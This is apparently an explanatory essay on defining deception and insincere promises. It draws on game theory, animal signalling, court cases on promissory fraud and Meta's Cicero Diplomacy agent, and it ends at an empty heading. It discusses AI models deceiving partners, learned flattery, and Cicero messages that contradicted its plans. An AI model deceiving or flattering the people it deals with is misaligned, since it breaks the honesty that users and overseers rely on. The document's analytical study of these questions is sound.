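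The main example in the 2023 paper is a war game, which *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) also uses. One player, S, is strong with a probability of 90% and weak otherwise. S knows her type, but the other player, T, does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T earns 1 if he attacks a weak S or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. S earns 2 if T does not attack. She also earns 1 if she defends when strong or retreats when weak.

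| S's type and action | S's payoff if T does not attack | S's payoff if T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if she retreats. A weak S would prefer to retreat, but T would then attack and she would earn 1 instead of 2. T learns nothing about S's type when she defends, but she is probably strong, so he does best not to attack.

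Now suppose that S is weak, and let φ be the proposition that she is strong. T does not attack. He would also not attack if he knew that S was strong, but he would attack if he knew that she was weak. He therefore believes φ, which is false.

To test S's intention, compare her policy of always defending with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Her average payoffs are:

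- always defending: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9
- the honest policy, if T attacks when she retreats: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8
- the honest policy, if T is certain not to attack: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0

S prefers always defending to honesty only because honesty would provoke an attack. If T would not attack either way, she would rather be honest. She therefore intentionally causes his decision not to attack.

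Finally, S does not believe φ. She defends whether she is strong or weak, so she would have acted the same way had φ been false. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T even though she says nothing.

Ward and colleagues also describe two cases that their definition should exclude. In one, a submarine truthfully signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and misleads the receiving submarine. The signaller wants the other submarine to avoid the mines, so she does not intend it to make the wrong decision. In the other, a tennis umpire calls a ball in when it was out. He intends the player to accept the call, but he believes it himself.

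The definition gives a stranger result for a salesman who sincerely thinks a car is safe but would say so even if he knew it wasn't. His pitch does not depend on whether the car is safe, so by the behavioural test he does not believe it is. If a customer relies on his word and the car is dangerous, this definition counts him as a deceiver, whereas the traditional one counts him as merely wrong. Ward and colleagues accept that behaviour may not reveal a player's beliefs and intentions. They also note that an all-or-nothing measure of belief may be less precise than a continuous one. For example, T counts as believing that S is strong although he should think there is a 10% chance that she is weak.

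Cheap talk creates a further difficulty. To find out whether Maria gives her friendly speech to influence the others' orders, an experimenter could ensure that they all order the cheap dish, tell her so, and see whether she stops. But the speech is free, so she might continue out of indifference even if she had been using it to influence them. In the 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a player's actual reasons if she always plays optimally, even when the game changes, and never chooses one policy over another unless it earns her strictly more. A player who keeps sending a message that no longer earns her anything violates the last condition. Charging a small fee for each message would help, because a player who sent messages only to influence the others would stop once she knew they would cooperate, while one who sent them out of affection might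 continue.

This test could also count Maria as a deceiver in the case where she kept her speech because it led others to order less. If she would drop the speech once they were certain to order the cheap dish, she intends to influence their decisions. The definition does not also require her to intend that they believe something false, so it can count her as a deceiver even if she has never thought about their beliefs.

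### Why silent defection cannot deceive

Suppose S and T each choose once in a social dilemma, simultaneously and without communicating. Let φ be the proposition that S will cooperate. T may be a conditional cooperator who believes φ and cooperates for that reason. If S plans to defect, she does not believe φ, and if she carries out her plan, φ is false.

The remaining condition, that S intentionally causes T's decision, cannot hold. In the diagram of the game, arrows run from each player's decision to both players' payoffs, but no arrow runs from S's decision to T's decision, so T will do the same thing whatever S does. Ward and colleagues proved in 2024 that a player can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from her decision, through that outcome, to her own payoff. No such path passes through T's decision, so S's defection does not deceive him, even if she hopes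 he will cooperate and profits when he does.

The same conclusion follows from most other definitions. The traditional definition and the functional account both require the deceiver's behaviour to mislead somebody, and Sobel's requires that some other available message would have left the receiver better informed. Chisholm and Feehan's definition also includes allowing someone to keep a false belief, but a player who cannot communicate cannot correct her partner, so it would be odd to say that she allowed him to remain mistaken. Players cannot communicate in the two-player experiment that Cera Palatsi and colleagues repeated with language models, so it can measure defection but not deception.

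Changing the rules can give T something to respond to.

| Change to the game | What T can respond to | How S might deceive him |
|---|---|---|
| S must announce her action | her announcement | promising to cooperate while planning to defect |
| S may announce her action or stay silent | her announcement or her silence | staying silent where people would expect a warning |
| S acts first and T sees what she does | her action | hiding a weakness, as in the war game |
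| The players meet repeatedly | her earlier actions | cooperating at first to gain trust she plans to exploit |

These changes make deception possible but not certain. An honest announcement also influences T's decision, and so does cooperation by someone who means to keep cooperating.

The table also shows that if S promises to cooperate and both players then choose at the same moment, any deception is in her promise. The promise can influence T's choice, but her defection still can't.

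Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple agent to play S in the war game, but removed the arrow from S's decision to T's during training so that the agent could not learn to influence its opponent. It learned the honest policy of retreating when weak, whereas an agent trained with the arrow learned to defend every time. Removing the same arrow in a social dilemma would prevent deception, but a selfish player would still defect.

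### Does a language model have beliefs and intentions?

The traditional definition applies only to someone with beliefs and intentions, and many researchers doubt that language models have either. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives several reasons for this doubt. Models may only be repeating patterns from their training text. They may be playing a character, in which case any beliefs belong to the character, not the model. Their behaviour is also unstable in ways that are hard to reconcile with settled beliefs.

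Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the more permissive view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. They add that such predictions can be much harder to make for models than for people or animals, because a change of context easily changes a model's beliefs, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Asking a model to imagine that it is a ruthless negotiator may therefore change the beliefs an experimenter is trying to measure. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recommends caution with words such as "deception" unless an experiment can show that the model privately kept an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone.

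One response is to define deception without referring to a model's beliefs. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Thormann discusses such a definition from Dung (2025). Roughly, a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs through behaviour that occurs because those beliefs serve its goals. Dung ascribes goals to a system whenever doing so helps explain or predict its behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks, since even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. But they may be too coarse to show whether deception explains a model's behaviour.

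Thormann mainly objects that behavioural definitions do not reliably distinguish deception from error. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although there isn't one. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and links to a forum, which convinces her. If the model's goal is to please users, and backing up its answers helps it do so, this example meets Dung's definition. Yet the model's answer matched what it internally represented as true. Dung agrees that in systems with beliefs, those beliefs matter more to deception than whether the behaviour serves a goal.

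Thormann replaces belief and desire with two simpler states, g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for "generalized"). A state is a g-belief or a g-desire because of its role in guiding behaviour. A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire that *q* together produce behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. The two must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour.

A thermostat meets this definition, though the contents of its g-beliefs and g-desires are very limited. If it g-believes that the room is at 17 degrees and g-desires 20, it turns the heating on. It would turn the heating off if instead the reading were 21 or the target were 16. A table does not qualify, because it cannot change what it does. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same escape does not qualify either, because the information about the predator cannot be separated from the instruction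 to flee. G-beliefs and g-desires do not require consciousness or a mind, so Thormann expects less controversy about whether language models have them.

In Thormann's definition, an entity E strategically deceives an agent A if:

- E's behaviour causes A to g-believe something false, or prevents A from g-believing the truth
- E g-believes that it is false
- the behaviour results from E's g-desire that A g-believe it, together with E's g-belief that the behaviour will have this effect

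A thermostat cannot deceive strategically because it has no states about what anyone else believes. A language model that promised to cooperate and then defected deceived its partner strategically only if, when it made the promise, it g-believed that it would defect and that the promise would lead its partner to expect cooperation. It must also have made the promise because it g-desired that its partner expect cooperation.

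This requires more than intending the partner's decision. Thormann excludes responses that a system has simply learned to produce, such as flattery that persists because users rated disagreement badly. By the same reasoning, the Maria who kept her friendly speech because it led others to order less is not a strategic deceiver, unless she g-desires that they misjudge her order and adapts the speech to achieve this. On the functional account, she is still deceptive. The disagreement is partly about what "deception" should mean, and an experimenter can avoid much of it by saying whether a model's messages misled its partners, whether training favoured the messages because they misled, and whether the model chose them for their effect on its partners' beliefs.

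Thormann finds some evidence for the necessary states in language models, but not enough to show that models deceive strategically. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that track whether a statement is true and others that track what a character in a story believes. When Yang, Sun and Buzsáki instructed models to lie but replaced their internal activity with activity from honest runs, the models answered honestly. It remains unclear whether a model represents the effect of its own words on a listener's beliefs, and whether this representation influences what it says. Thormann suggests looking for such representations while a model gives a deceptive answer, then disrupting them. If the model became worse at deceiving, this would be evidence that it had been choosing its words for their effect on the listener's beliefs.

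## What do deceptive animal signals teach about selfish play?

Biologists can rarely find out what an animal believes or intends, if anything. Most therefore define deception by how the receiver of a signal responds and who gains from the response. By that definition, an animal can cheat its partner without deceiving it, just as a diner who is splitting the bill can order the expensive dish without lying about it.

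### Signals and cues

In 2003 John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receivers' response has evolved too. A cue also carries information, but it did not evolve to do so. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) gives the example of lengthening days, which indicate spring to plants that flower in response.

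When Maria orders the expensive dish because she wants it, her order is a cue. Her companions can learn from it what she might do next week, but she did not choose it for its effect on them. Her announcement is closer to a signal, because it can only influence the others. Cooperating at an early dinner resembles a signal if she does it so that the others will trust her, and a cue if she would have done it anyway.

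### How biologists define deception

According to Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, deception occurs when:

- a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X
- X is not the case

Subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys, for example, sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and gets the callers more food. Here Y is the call and X is the presence of a predator. An observer can work out what the call means without knowing any monkey's thoughts, because monkeys usually give it when a predator is nearby, and those that hear it do what would protect them from one.

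Searcy and Nowicki adapted this definition from Robert Mitchell's 1986 version, which did not require the signaller to benefit. Mitchell's version could not distinguish deception from error, since a monkey that gave an alarm call after mistaking a falling branch for a hawk would count as a deceiver. To biologists, an animal benefits if its action increases the share of its genes in later generations, so an observer can judge benefit without knowing what the animal wants.

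Even with this addition, some honest mistakes count as deception. If the monkey that saw the branch happened to find food the others had dropped, it would meet all three conditions by luck. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), avoids this by requiring that signals of the same type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte would leave out benefit and harm and use a version of the functional account instead. They also doubt that deception needs a signal. The Australian sea dragon looks like seaweed, and its disguise works when other animals don't respond to it.

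Biologists, like philosophers, disagree about whether silence can be deceptive. Marc Hauser counts it as deception if an animal benefits from withholding a signal that it typically gives in that situation. Searcy and Nowicki doubt that this is deception. Suppose an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat. Its neighbours would like to hear about smaller finds too, but its calls are still reliable, and keeping quiet about a small meal doesn't break its convention.

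### Cleaners that bite

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, which biologists call its clients. It would rather eat the mucus that protects their skin. When it bites off some mucus, the client usually jolts, so an observer can count the bites. Clients whose range includes several cleaners tend to swim away and try another one next time, while those with access to only one cleaner tend to chase it.

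A cleaner fish that bites its client is defecting, since it takes the meal it prefers at the client's expense. Whether it is also deceiving the client, which held still to lose its parasites, depends on what a cleaner's presence signals. It signals that a fish that removes parasites is there, which is true. It doesn't signal that there will be no bites, since even ordinary cleaners make larger clients jolt two or three times per 100 seconds.

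Some blennies, by contrast, look like cleaner wrasse and use the resemblance to get close enough to bite. The client responds as if a cleaner were there when none is, and the blenny gets a meal, so all three of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions hold. The bite may harm the client equally in both cases, but only the blenny has misled the client about what kind of fish it is.

Researchers can tell a cleaner that sometimes cheats from a mimic by looking at more than its bites. *Comparative behavioural observations demonstrate the 'cleaner' shrimp Periclimenes yucatanicus engages in true symbiotic cleaning interactions* (2017) examined whether a Caribbean shrimp was a genuine cleaner or a mimic that exploited fish. The shrimp cheated in some interactions but not all, and it was not significantly more likely to cheat than an established cleaner species. Some of its cleaning bouts lasted more than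 a minute, and the researchers concluded that it was a genuine cleaner.

### Good service as bait

Between the cleaner that bites and the blenny is a cleaner that treats some clients well in order to exploit others. Bshary (2002), in *Biting cleaner fish use altruism to deceive image-scoring client reef fish*, watched 47 adult cleaner wrasse in the Egyptian Red Sea for ten minutes each. Five of them bit unusually often. Bshary then observed those five and 11 normal cleaners for a total of 59 hours. Bshary and D'Souza (2005), in *Cooperation in communication networks*, give the median number of jolts per 100 seconds of cleaning:

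| Client | Biting cleaners | Normal cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fish with a choice of cleaners | 18 | 3 |
| Larger residents with one cleaner | 12 | 2 |
| Small residents with one cleaner | 6 | 6 |

The biting cleaners bit small residents no more than other cleaners did, and in about half of their interactions with them they did not feed at all. Instead, they hovered over the resident's back with their mouths pointing away from it and massaged it with their fins. Other cleaners massaged small residents without feeding about one time in ten.

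The cleaner gains nothing from a small fish by massaging it, but other clients may be watching. Arriving clients that saw an interaction end peacefully almost always invited the cleaner to inspect them, while those that saw it end in conflict hardly ever did. Bshary suggested that the massages attracted larger clients, which the cleaner then bit.

The order of events supports this. After a massage-only interaction, 70% of the next interactions ended in a conflict over a bite, compared with an expected 55%. Massages followed 46% of conflicts, almost exactly the expected 45%. This counts against another explanation, that the cleaner was trying to make peace with a client it had just bitten and massaged the nearest fish by mistake. Cleaners do massage clients they have just cheated, but if that explained these massages, they should have followed conflicts more often than expected.

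Bshary calls this tactical deception, meaning the use of a normal signal out of context so that receivers give their usual response, which benefits the signaller and harms the receivers. The definition doesn't depend on what the cleaner understands. A cleaner has more than 2,000 interactions a day, so it has plenty of opportunity to learn by trial and error that massages bring in large clients.

It is still a borderline case. The small fish does get a massage, just as the receiver in the two-round dilemma does benefit from an imitator's early cooperation. The onlooker is misled because it infers that it will get the same treatment. The evidence is also incomplete, because Bshary did not record whether larger fish were nearby when a massage began. Bshary and D'Souza think it more likely that biting cleaners massage small fish whether or not others are watching, since large clients are unwilling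 to wait.

Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, tried to produce the same pattern experimentally. They injected cleaners with cortisol, a stress hormone that signals a need for energy. Injected cleaners from a reef with many cleaners and clients bit large clients more than small ones. They also massaged small clients more, although the statistical evidence for this was marginal. Injected cleaners from a quieter reef cheated more, especially on small clients.

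The cleaners from the busy reef achieved this mostly by biting small clients less. Their bites on large clients did not rise significantly, and the researchers could not check whether those bites followed the massages. They concede that the cleaners may have been trying to attract clients when hungry "rather than to deceive per se". A business that improves its service to win customers does the same, and we would call it deceptive only if it planned to treat the new customers worse.

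### Fireflies and mantis shrimps

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* eat males of another genus, *Photinus*. A *Photinus* male flashes as he flies, and a female of his own species answers. *Photuris* females answer too, and try to catch the males that approach. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (2024) found that *Photuris* females attract males mainly by answering their flashes. The male responds as if he had found a mate when he has not, and the female may get a meal.

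The trick often fails. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (2022) recorded more failed hunts than successful ones in the field, because many males kept their distance or dropped from their perches when a hunter came near. The study did not compare the hunters' flashes with those of *Photinus* females, so it left open whether the hunters were imitating them.

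Mantis shrimps deceive members of their own species. They live in cavities and defend them with clubbed limbs strong enough to smash shells. For four to ten days after moulting, a mantis shrimp is soft and cannot hurt a hard-shelled intruder. Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell (1983) let intruders approach newly moulted and hard-shelled residents, in an experiment that Mykietiak (2010) summarises in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*. Newly moulted residents spread their limbs in a threat display in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19, and tended to attack instead. If an intruder did not back down, the soft resident always fled.

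In these trials, a threat was therefore a better sign of weakness than of strength. It can still be a sign of strength in the wild, because most residents there are presumably between moults. If 5% of residents are soft, and all residents threaten at the rates in the experiment, 18% of threats are bluffs. Bluffs become the majority only when more than about 19% of residents are soft. Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons later built a game theory model in which the strongest and the weakest animals both threaten and the signal remains effective. According to the University of Rochester, where Adams worked, Adams compared this to poker, in which raising on a weak hand is sometimes profitable.

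The ethologist Robert Hinde argued that an animal torn between attack and retreat cannot itself predict which it will do, so an animal that threatens and then runs away may not have been bluffing. But a newly moulted mantis shrimp is too soft-shelled to carry out its threat at the time it makes it. Its soft shell shows that the threat was empty from the start, as a private plan would. Most experiments on promises lack this kind of evidence.

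### Mitchell's levels of deception

The behaviour of all these animals can meet the same functional definition but may have very different causes. Mitchell distinguished four levels of deception by what produces it. The examples below are from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which merges the second and third levels.

| Level | What produces the deception | Example |
|---|---|---|
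| 1 | a fixed appearance | a stick insect looks like a twig |
| 2 | an innate response to circumstances | an opossum plays dead when threatened |
| 3 | a habit learned because it paid | a dog whines to go out when it only wants to play in the garden |
| 4 | a choice made for its effect on another's mind | a poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold |

A blenny's colours belong to the first level. A firefly's answer to a male's flash is probably at the second, because the firefly gives it only when a male has signalled. If Bshary's explanation is right, the cleaner's massages are at the third, but nobody has ruled out that they are a hormonal response, which would be closer to the second.

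The third and fourth levels are the hardest to tell apart. The dog's owner forms a false belief, but the dog may know only that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting out of habit, since a deceiver who expects to be disbelieved would stop, as a poker player stops bluffing when expecting a call.

A single incident is seldom enough to determine the level. Binning and colleagues retell a well-known anecdote in which a young baboon, which nobody had attacked, screamed near an adult with attractive food. Its mother chased the adult, which dropped the food, and the young baboon ate it. Observers concluded that the young baboon had meant to fool its mother. But it might have screamed near food before for some other reason and learned that screaming got it fed.

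### Is a false signal deceptive if receivers expect it?

Once false signals have existed long enough, receivers may adjust to them. Clients of cleaner fish may already do this. Bshary and D'Souza found in preliminary data that onlookers were less likely to invite a cleaner they had seen with a small resident than one they had seen with a choosy client. If receivers correctly allow for false signals, it is unclear whether the signals still deceive them.

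*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* sets out the problem with an imaginary male firefly exploring a patch of forest that may contain a mate, a predator or nothing. At first only mates flash. Then predators begin to copy them, and eventually the males learn (or evolve) to expect this.

| What the patch contains | Before any flash | After a flash, if only mates flash | After a flash, if predators always flash too |
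|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The first predator to flash deceives the male by any account of deception, because he becomes certain that no predator is there. Once males have adjusted, a predator's flash moves them closer to the truth, raising the probability they give to a predator being there from 1/6 to 1/3. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis conclude that the flash is then "not actually misleading or deceptive", even though it seems so, and that the predator has merely failed to reveal the whole truth.

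Skyrms's account gives the opposite answer. It measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state *q* as

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂(P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*))

The information a message carries about a state is positive if the message makes that state more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. A message carries misinformation if it makes the true state less probable or a false one more probable. The predator's flash carries one bit of information about the predator, but also one bit about a mate that isn't there, so it misinforms the male. It is deceptive because this misinformation systematically benefits predators and harms the males that meet them.

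But this test also counts some honest signals as misinformation. Suppose a species has one alarm call for both hawks and snakes. When a hawk appears, the call also raises the probability of a snake, so it carries misinformation, even though the caller has told its neighbours as much as it can. Under Skyrms's account, only the conditions about benefit and harm keep the call from counting as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis therefore have some reason to distinguish misleading a receiver from leaving it partly uninformed.

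Their own answer has trouble with a case from a reader's comment on the essay. A seeker wants an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Everyone knows that two thirds of the witnesses are helpful and the rest send people in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's belief in the truth increases, because he now gives the north a 1/3 chance instead of 1/4. But he gives the south a 2/3 chance, so he walks away from the object. It would be odd to deny that the witness deceived him.

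To explain what is false about such signals, Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett take a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Fireflies looking for mates both gain if the flash means "mate here", so that is what it means, and the flash is false when a predator sends it, however many predators do so. Sobel's definition also counts the predator's flash as deceptive, provided she could have sent a different flash that the male would have recognised as a predator's.

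The better view seems to be that an expected false signal can still deceive. Males approach flashes because a mate is more likely to be there, and predators flash because males approach. A male that expects some predators can judge whether flashes are worth following in general, but not which flash to avoid. Even if every approach to a predator were fatal, he should still follow flashes as long as the loss from being eaten was less than twice the gain from mating. His correct beliefs about fireflies in general therefore do not protect him from a particular predator. Searcy and Nowicki likewise call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by assessing it than by ignoring it, which allows for individual signals that deceive.

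### What carries over to artificial players

To apply the biologists' conditions to artificial players, researchers would need to know what usually follows a promise to cooperate in the group they are studying, whether the partner acted on the promise, and whether the player that broke it gained. A false promise that every partner ignores fails the second condition, as a firefly's flash would if males stopped responding to it. The cleaner fish also suggest a test for cooperation used as bait. Researchers could check whether exploitation follows generous moves more often than chance, and whether the partners who receive the generosity are the ones who suffer later.

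Benefit is harder to transfer from animals to language models. A deceptive signal spreads among animals because it helps the signaller to reproduce, but the points a language model wins in an experiment usually have no effect on its future behaviour. An experimenter can count those points as the model's benefit, but the points cannot explain why the model tends to make false promises. The explanation would be in its training, which also blurs Mitchell's distinction between innate and learned behaviour.

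Words are easier to interpret than flashes. Biologists have to infer a signal's meaning from many observations, whereas "I will cooperate" has a meaning in English before the game starts, so a player can lie with it in the first round. But announcements are cheap talk, meaning that making one does not itself change a player's payoff. Many biologists think some animal signals stay honest because they are so demanding that a weak animal cannot produce the display a strong one can. Announcements make no such demand, so their honesty would have to depend on something else, such as partners that punish cheats as resident fish do.

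Finally, biologists expect signals to be honest on average because receivers that lose by responding tend to die out or learn to stop responding. Players that meet for a few rounds have had little chance to adjust to one another, and any expectations they bring from elsewhere may not fit their partners. Fallis and Lewis's argument applies only to receivers who already make the right allowance for false signals, so an experimenter would have to measure what the partner expected before using the argument to excuse a false promise.

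## When is a broken promise a lie, and when a change of mind?

Insincerity in a promise isn't directly visible, so to tell whether someone who broke a promise was lying, an observer has to find out what she planned when she made it, then compare that plan with what she said and what she did.

### The timing test

This timing test depends on the plan the player held when she promised. A plan recorded an hour earlier or later is only indirect evidence of what she planned at that moment.

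Suppose Maria messages her companions at noon that she will order the cheap dish. The waiter comes at eight, and she orders last. In every version of the story, she orders the expensive dish.

| When she decided on the expensive dish | What she did next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before noon | sent the message anyway | a lie |
| At six | told the others | a change of mind, openly admitted |
| At six | said nothing | a sincere promise, then silence while the others relied on it |
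| At six | repeated the promise at seven | a sincere promise, then a lie |
| After the others had ordered | ordered | a change of mind, too late for a warning to help |

The third row is the hard case. Maria's message was true when she sent it, so she did not lie. But from six o'clock her companions have a false belief because of her message, and she could correct it. She may have a reason not to, because if the other four will order cheap only as long as they expect her to, a warning would reduce her payoff from 6.80 to 2.00.

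Carson's view of withholding fits this case, since someone who has received a promise can usually expect to be told if it will not be kept. If Maria keeps quiet so that the others will go on trusting her, she seems to deceive them from six o'clock onwards, although she never lies. If she forgets to tell them, she is careless.

### How courts draw the line

Courts have long dealt with this problem, because people who lose money on a broken promise often want to sue for fraud. Ayres and Klass (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, explain why breaking a promise is not in itself lying. A promise puts the speaker under an obligation, and an obligation is neither true nor false. But a promise usually also conveys that the speaker intends to keep it, and that can be false. Lawyers call it promissory fraud when someone makes a promise without intending to keep it. In the Grimms' story of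 the frog prince, for example, the king's daughter promises the frog her company if he fetches her golden ball, while thinking that he is talking nonsense.

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English Court of Appeal case, a company's directors had borrowed money from the public. Their prospectus said they would use it to alter their buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop a supply of fish, but they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. When a lender sued, they argued that they had only stated an intention and could not be liable for failing to carry it out.

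The judges disagreed. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that a man's state of mind "is as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he admitted that it is very difficult to prove. The judges relied on the directors' answers in court and on what the directors had known when they issued the prospectus. The directors had approved the prospectus at a board meeting that also considered the company's finances. At the time, the company owed £5,000 to its bankers and another £5,000 to a second lender.

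The government lacked this sort of evidence in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), decided by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Countrywide had contracted to sell mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, and had promised that each loan would be of investment quality on the day of its sale. The government presented evidence that executives later learned many of the loans were bad and sold them anyway. A jury found fraud, and the trial judge imposed penalties of more than $1.2 billion. The appeals court reversed the judgment because the government had not tried to prove that Countrywide meant to break its promise when it signed the contracts.

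The judges compared Countrywide to a supplier who agrees to deliver widgets for five years and intends to meet the agreed standard. After several good deliveries, he has production problems and knowingly ships substandard widgets without saying so. He has deliberately broken his contract, but the judges would not call this fraud.

The supplier's position is much like Maria's at six o'clock. The government argued that Countrywide had repeated its promise at every sale, so each sale of a bad loan would have been a new lie. The Second Circuit rejected this because the contracts were worded as promises made at signing. It left open whether silence can be fraud when someone has a duty to speak. It also distinguished cases in which people had hidden a breach with false certificates or bills, since those were new false statements.

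The House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ray* (1973) reached the opposite conclusion about a restaurant customer. He had ordered a meal expecting his companion to lend him the money, then decided not to pay and waited for a chance to escape. The majority held that by ordering he had represented that he intended to pay, and that this representation continued while he sat there. Lord Reid dissented, saying that "Deception, to my mind, implies something positive" and that the man had only waited.

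The two cases suggest asking, for any game with announcements, whether players can correct an announcement before they act. If players can talk until they act, their partners may reasonably treat an uncorrected promise as still in force. If each player speaks only once, a player who later changes her mind can't say so, and the others can't infer anything from her silence.

### What counts as evidence of the original plan?

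The Second Circuit quoted another court's view that a later breach is "not in and of itself evidence" of an intention to deceive. *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Ayres and Klass, 2006) treats a breach as some evidence of the promiser's original intention, but never as sufficient proof of it.

A broken promise always makes it more likely that the promise was insincere, but how likely depends on how often sincere promisers change their minds. Suppose that 20 of every 100 promises are insincere and all 20 are broken. If 10% of the 80 sincere promisers change their minds, 28 promises are broken in total, and 20 of those (71%) were insincere. If half of the sincere promisers change their minds, 60 promises are broken, and only a third of those were insincere.

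To judge whether a promiser meant to keep her promise, Ayres and Klass would also look at whether she broke it soon after making it with no change in circumstances, whether she prepared to keep it, and whether she had broken similar promises without an excuse. If she believed that keeping her promise would be in her interest, she probably meant to keep it, but a selfish player in a one-shot social dilemma never believes this.

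A promiser may also plan neither to keep her word nor to break it. In one of Ayres and Klass's examples, Leona signs a contract that gives her a year to buy Donald's land for $100,000 and obliges her to pay him $5,000 if she doesn't. She hasn't said that she intends to buy, but Donald will assume that she hasn't ruled it out. She has, because she only wants to keep the land from a competitor. She pays the $5,000 and breaks no promise, yet she has misled him. The example depends on the difference between not intending to do something and intending not to do it. Someone who makes an ordinary promise while undecided lacks the intention she conveys, but she isn't planning to break her word.

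Most sincere intentions also have conditions. A supplier can honestly promise to deliver even though he wouldn't if his factory burned down. Ayres and Klass are less tolerant of a promiser who will keep her word only until she gets a better offer. They point out that people care about a promiser's intentions because they want to predict what she will do. So they propose that a promise should convey at least a 50% chance of performance, unless the context suggests otherwise. By that standard, someone who sincerely plans to keep a promise can still misrepresent how likely she is to keep it.

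### Why people keep promises

People often keep a promise even when breaking it would earn them more. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg tested whether they do so because they dislike breaking their word or because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them.

Pairs of participants exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make the decision. The decider could take 14 and leave the other person nothing, or take 10 and give the other person a five-in-six chance of 12. Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner, who had been talking to somebody else. The deciders learned of the switch and could read the messages the new partner had received, but the partners did not know they had been switched. A new partner who had received a promise from somebody else therefore had the same reason to expect generosity as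 the original one.

Roughly three quarters of the deciders who had made a promise were generous to the person they had promised. Among those paired with a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, only a little over half were generous. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, apart from any wish to meet expectations. For such people, a promise is itself a reason not to change the plan. The choices do not show whether those who broke their promises had meant to keep them.

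If people dislike lying, those who plan to defect should avoid saying anything plainly false. Consistent with this, *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh et al., 2019) found that looser wording was linked to less cooperation in conversations on *Golden Balls*, where contestants choose to split the jackpot about 53% of the time. The study sorted statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. "I will split" is both, "I want us both to go home happy" is only implicit, and "I'll split if you do" is conditional.

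Vague wording makes the timing test harder to apply. A contestant who plans to steal might say that she wants everyone to go home happy. This may be true, but if she says it to make her opponent think she will split, she is deceiving him without lying.

### How Cicero's messages followed its plans

The best-known dispute about an AI system's broken promises concerns Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves simultaneously, and no agreement is binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered Cicero in 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the human players' average.

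Cicero combined a planner with a language model:

1. The planner predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chose Cicero's moves for the turn.
2. It gave the language model these moves, along with the moves it wanted the recipient to make.
3. The language model wrote a message to match, and filters removed messages that looked nonsensical, contradicted the plan or were bad strategy.
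4. Cicero planned again every time it sent or received a message. At the end of the turn, it played its latest plan.

Cicero's language model learned from human games to match messages to plans. Bakhtin and colleagues labelled each human message with the moves its sender would probably have been planning if the message was honest. During play, the model therefore tended to write what an honest player with Cicero's current plan would write. The researchers described the result as "largely honest and helpful".

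Experts judged 93% of a sample of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan, and in a separate test the filter caught 65% of contradictions. So Cicero sometimes promised one thing while planning another because the language model had made a mistake. The timing test would count such a message as insincere, but the message is an error rather than a lie unless something in the system represented the statement as false.

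The plan behind a message also covered only the current turn. For later turns, the language model received moves from a second model that imitated human players. If Cicero promised peace for the next three game years, it might have had no plan of its own for most of that time.

### Did Cicero change its mind?

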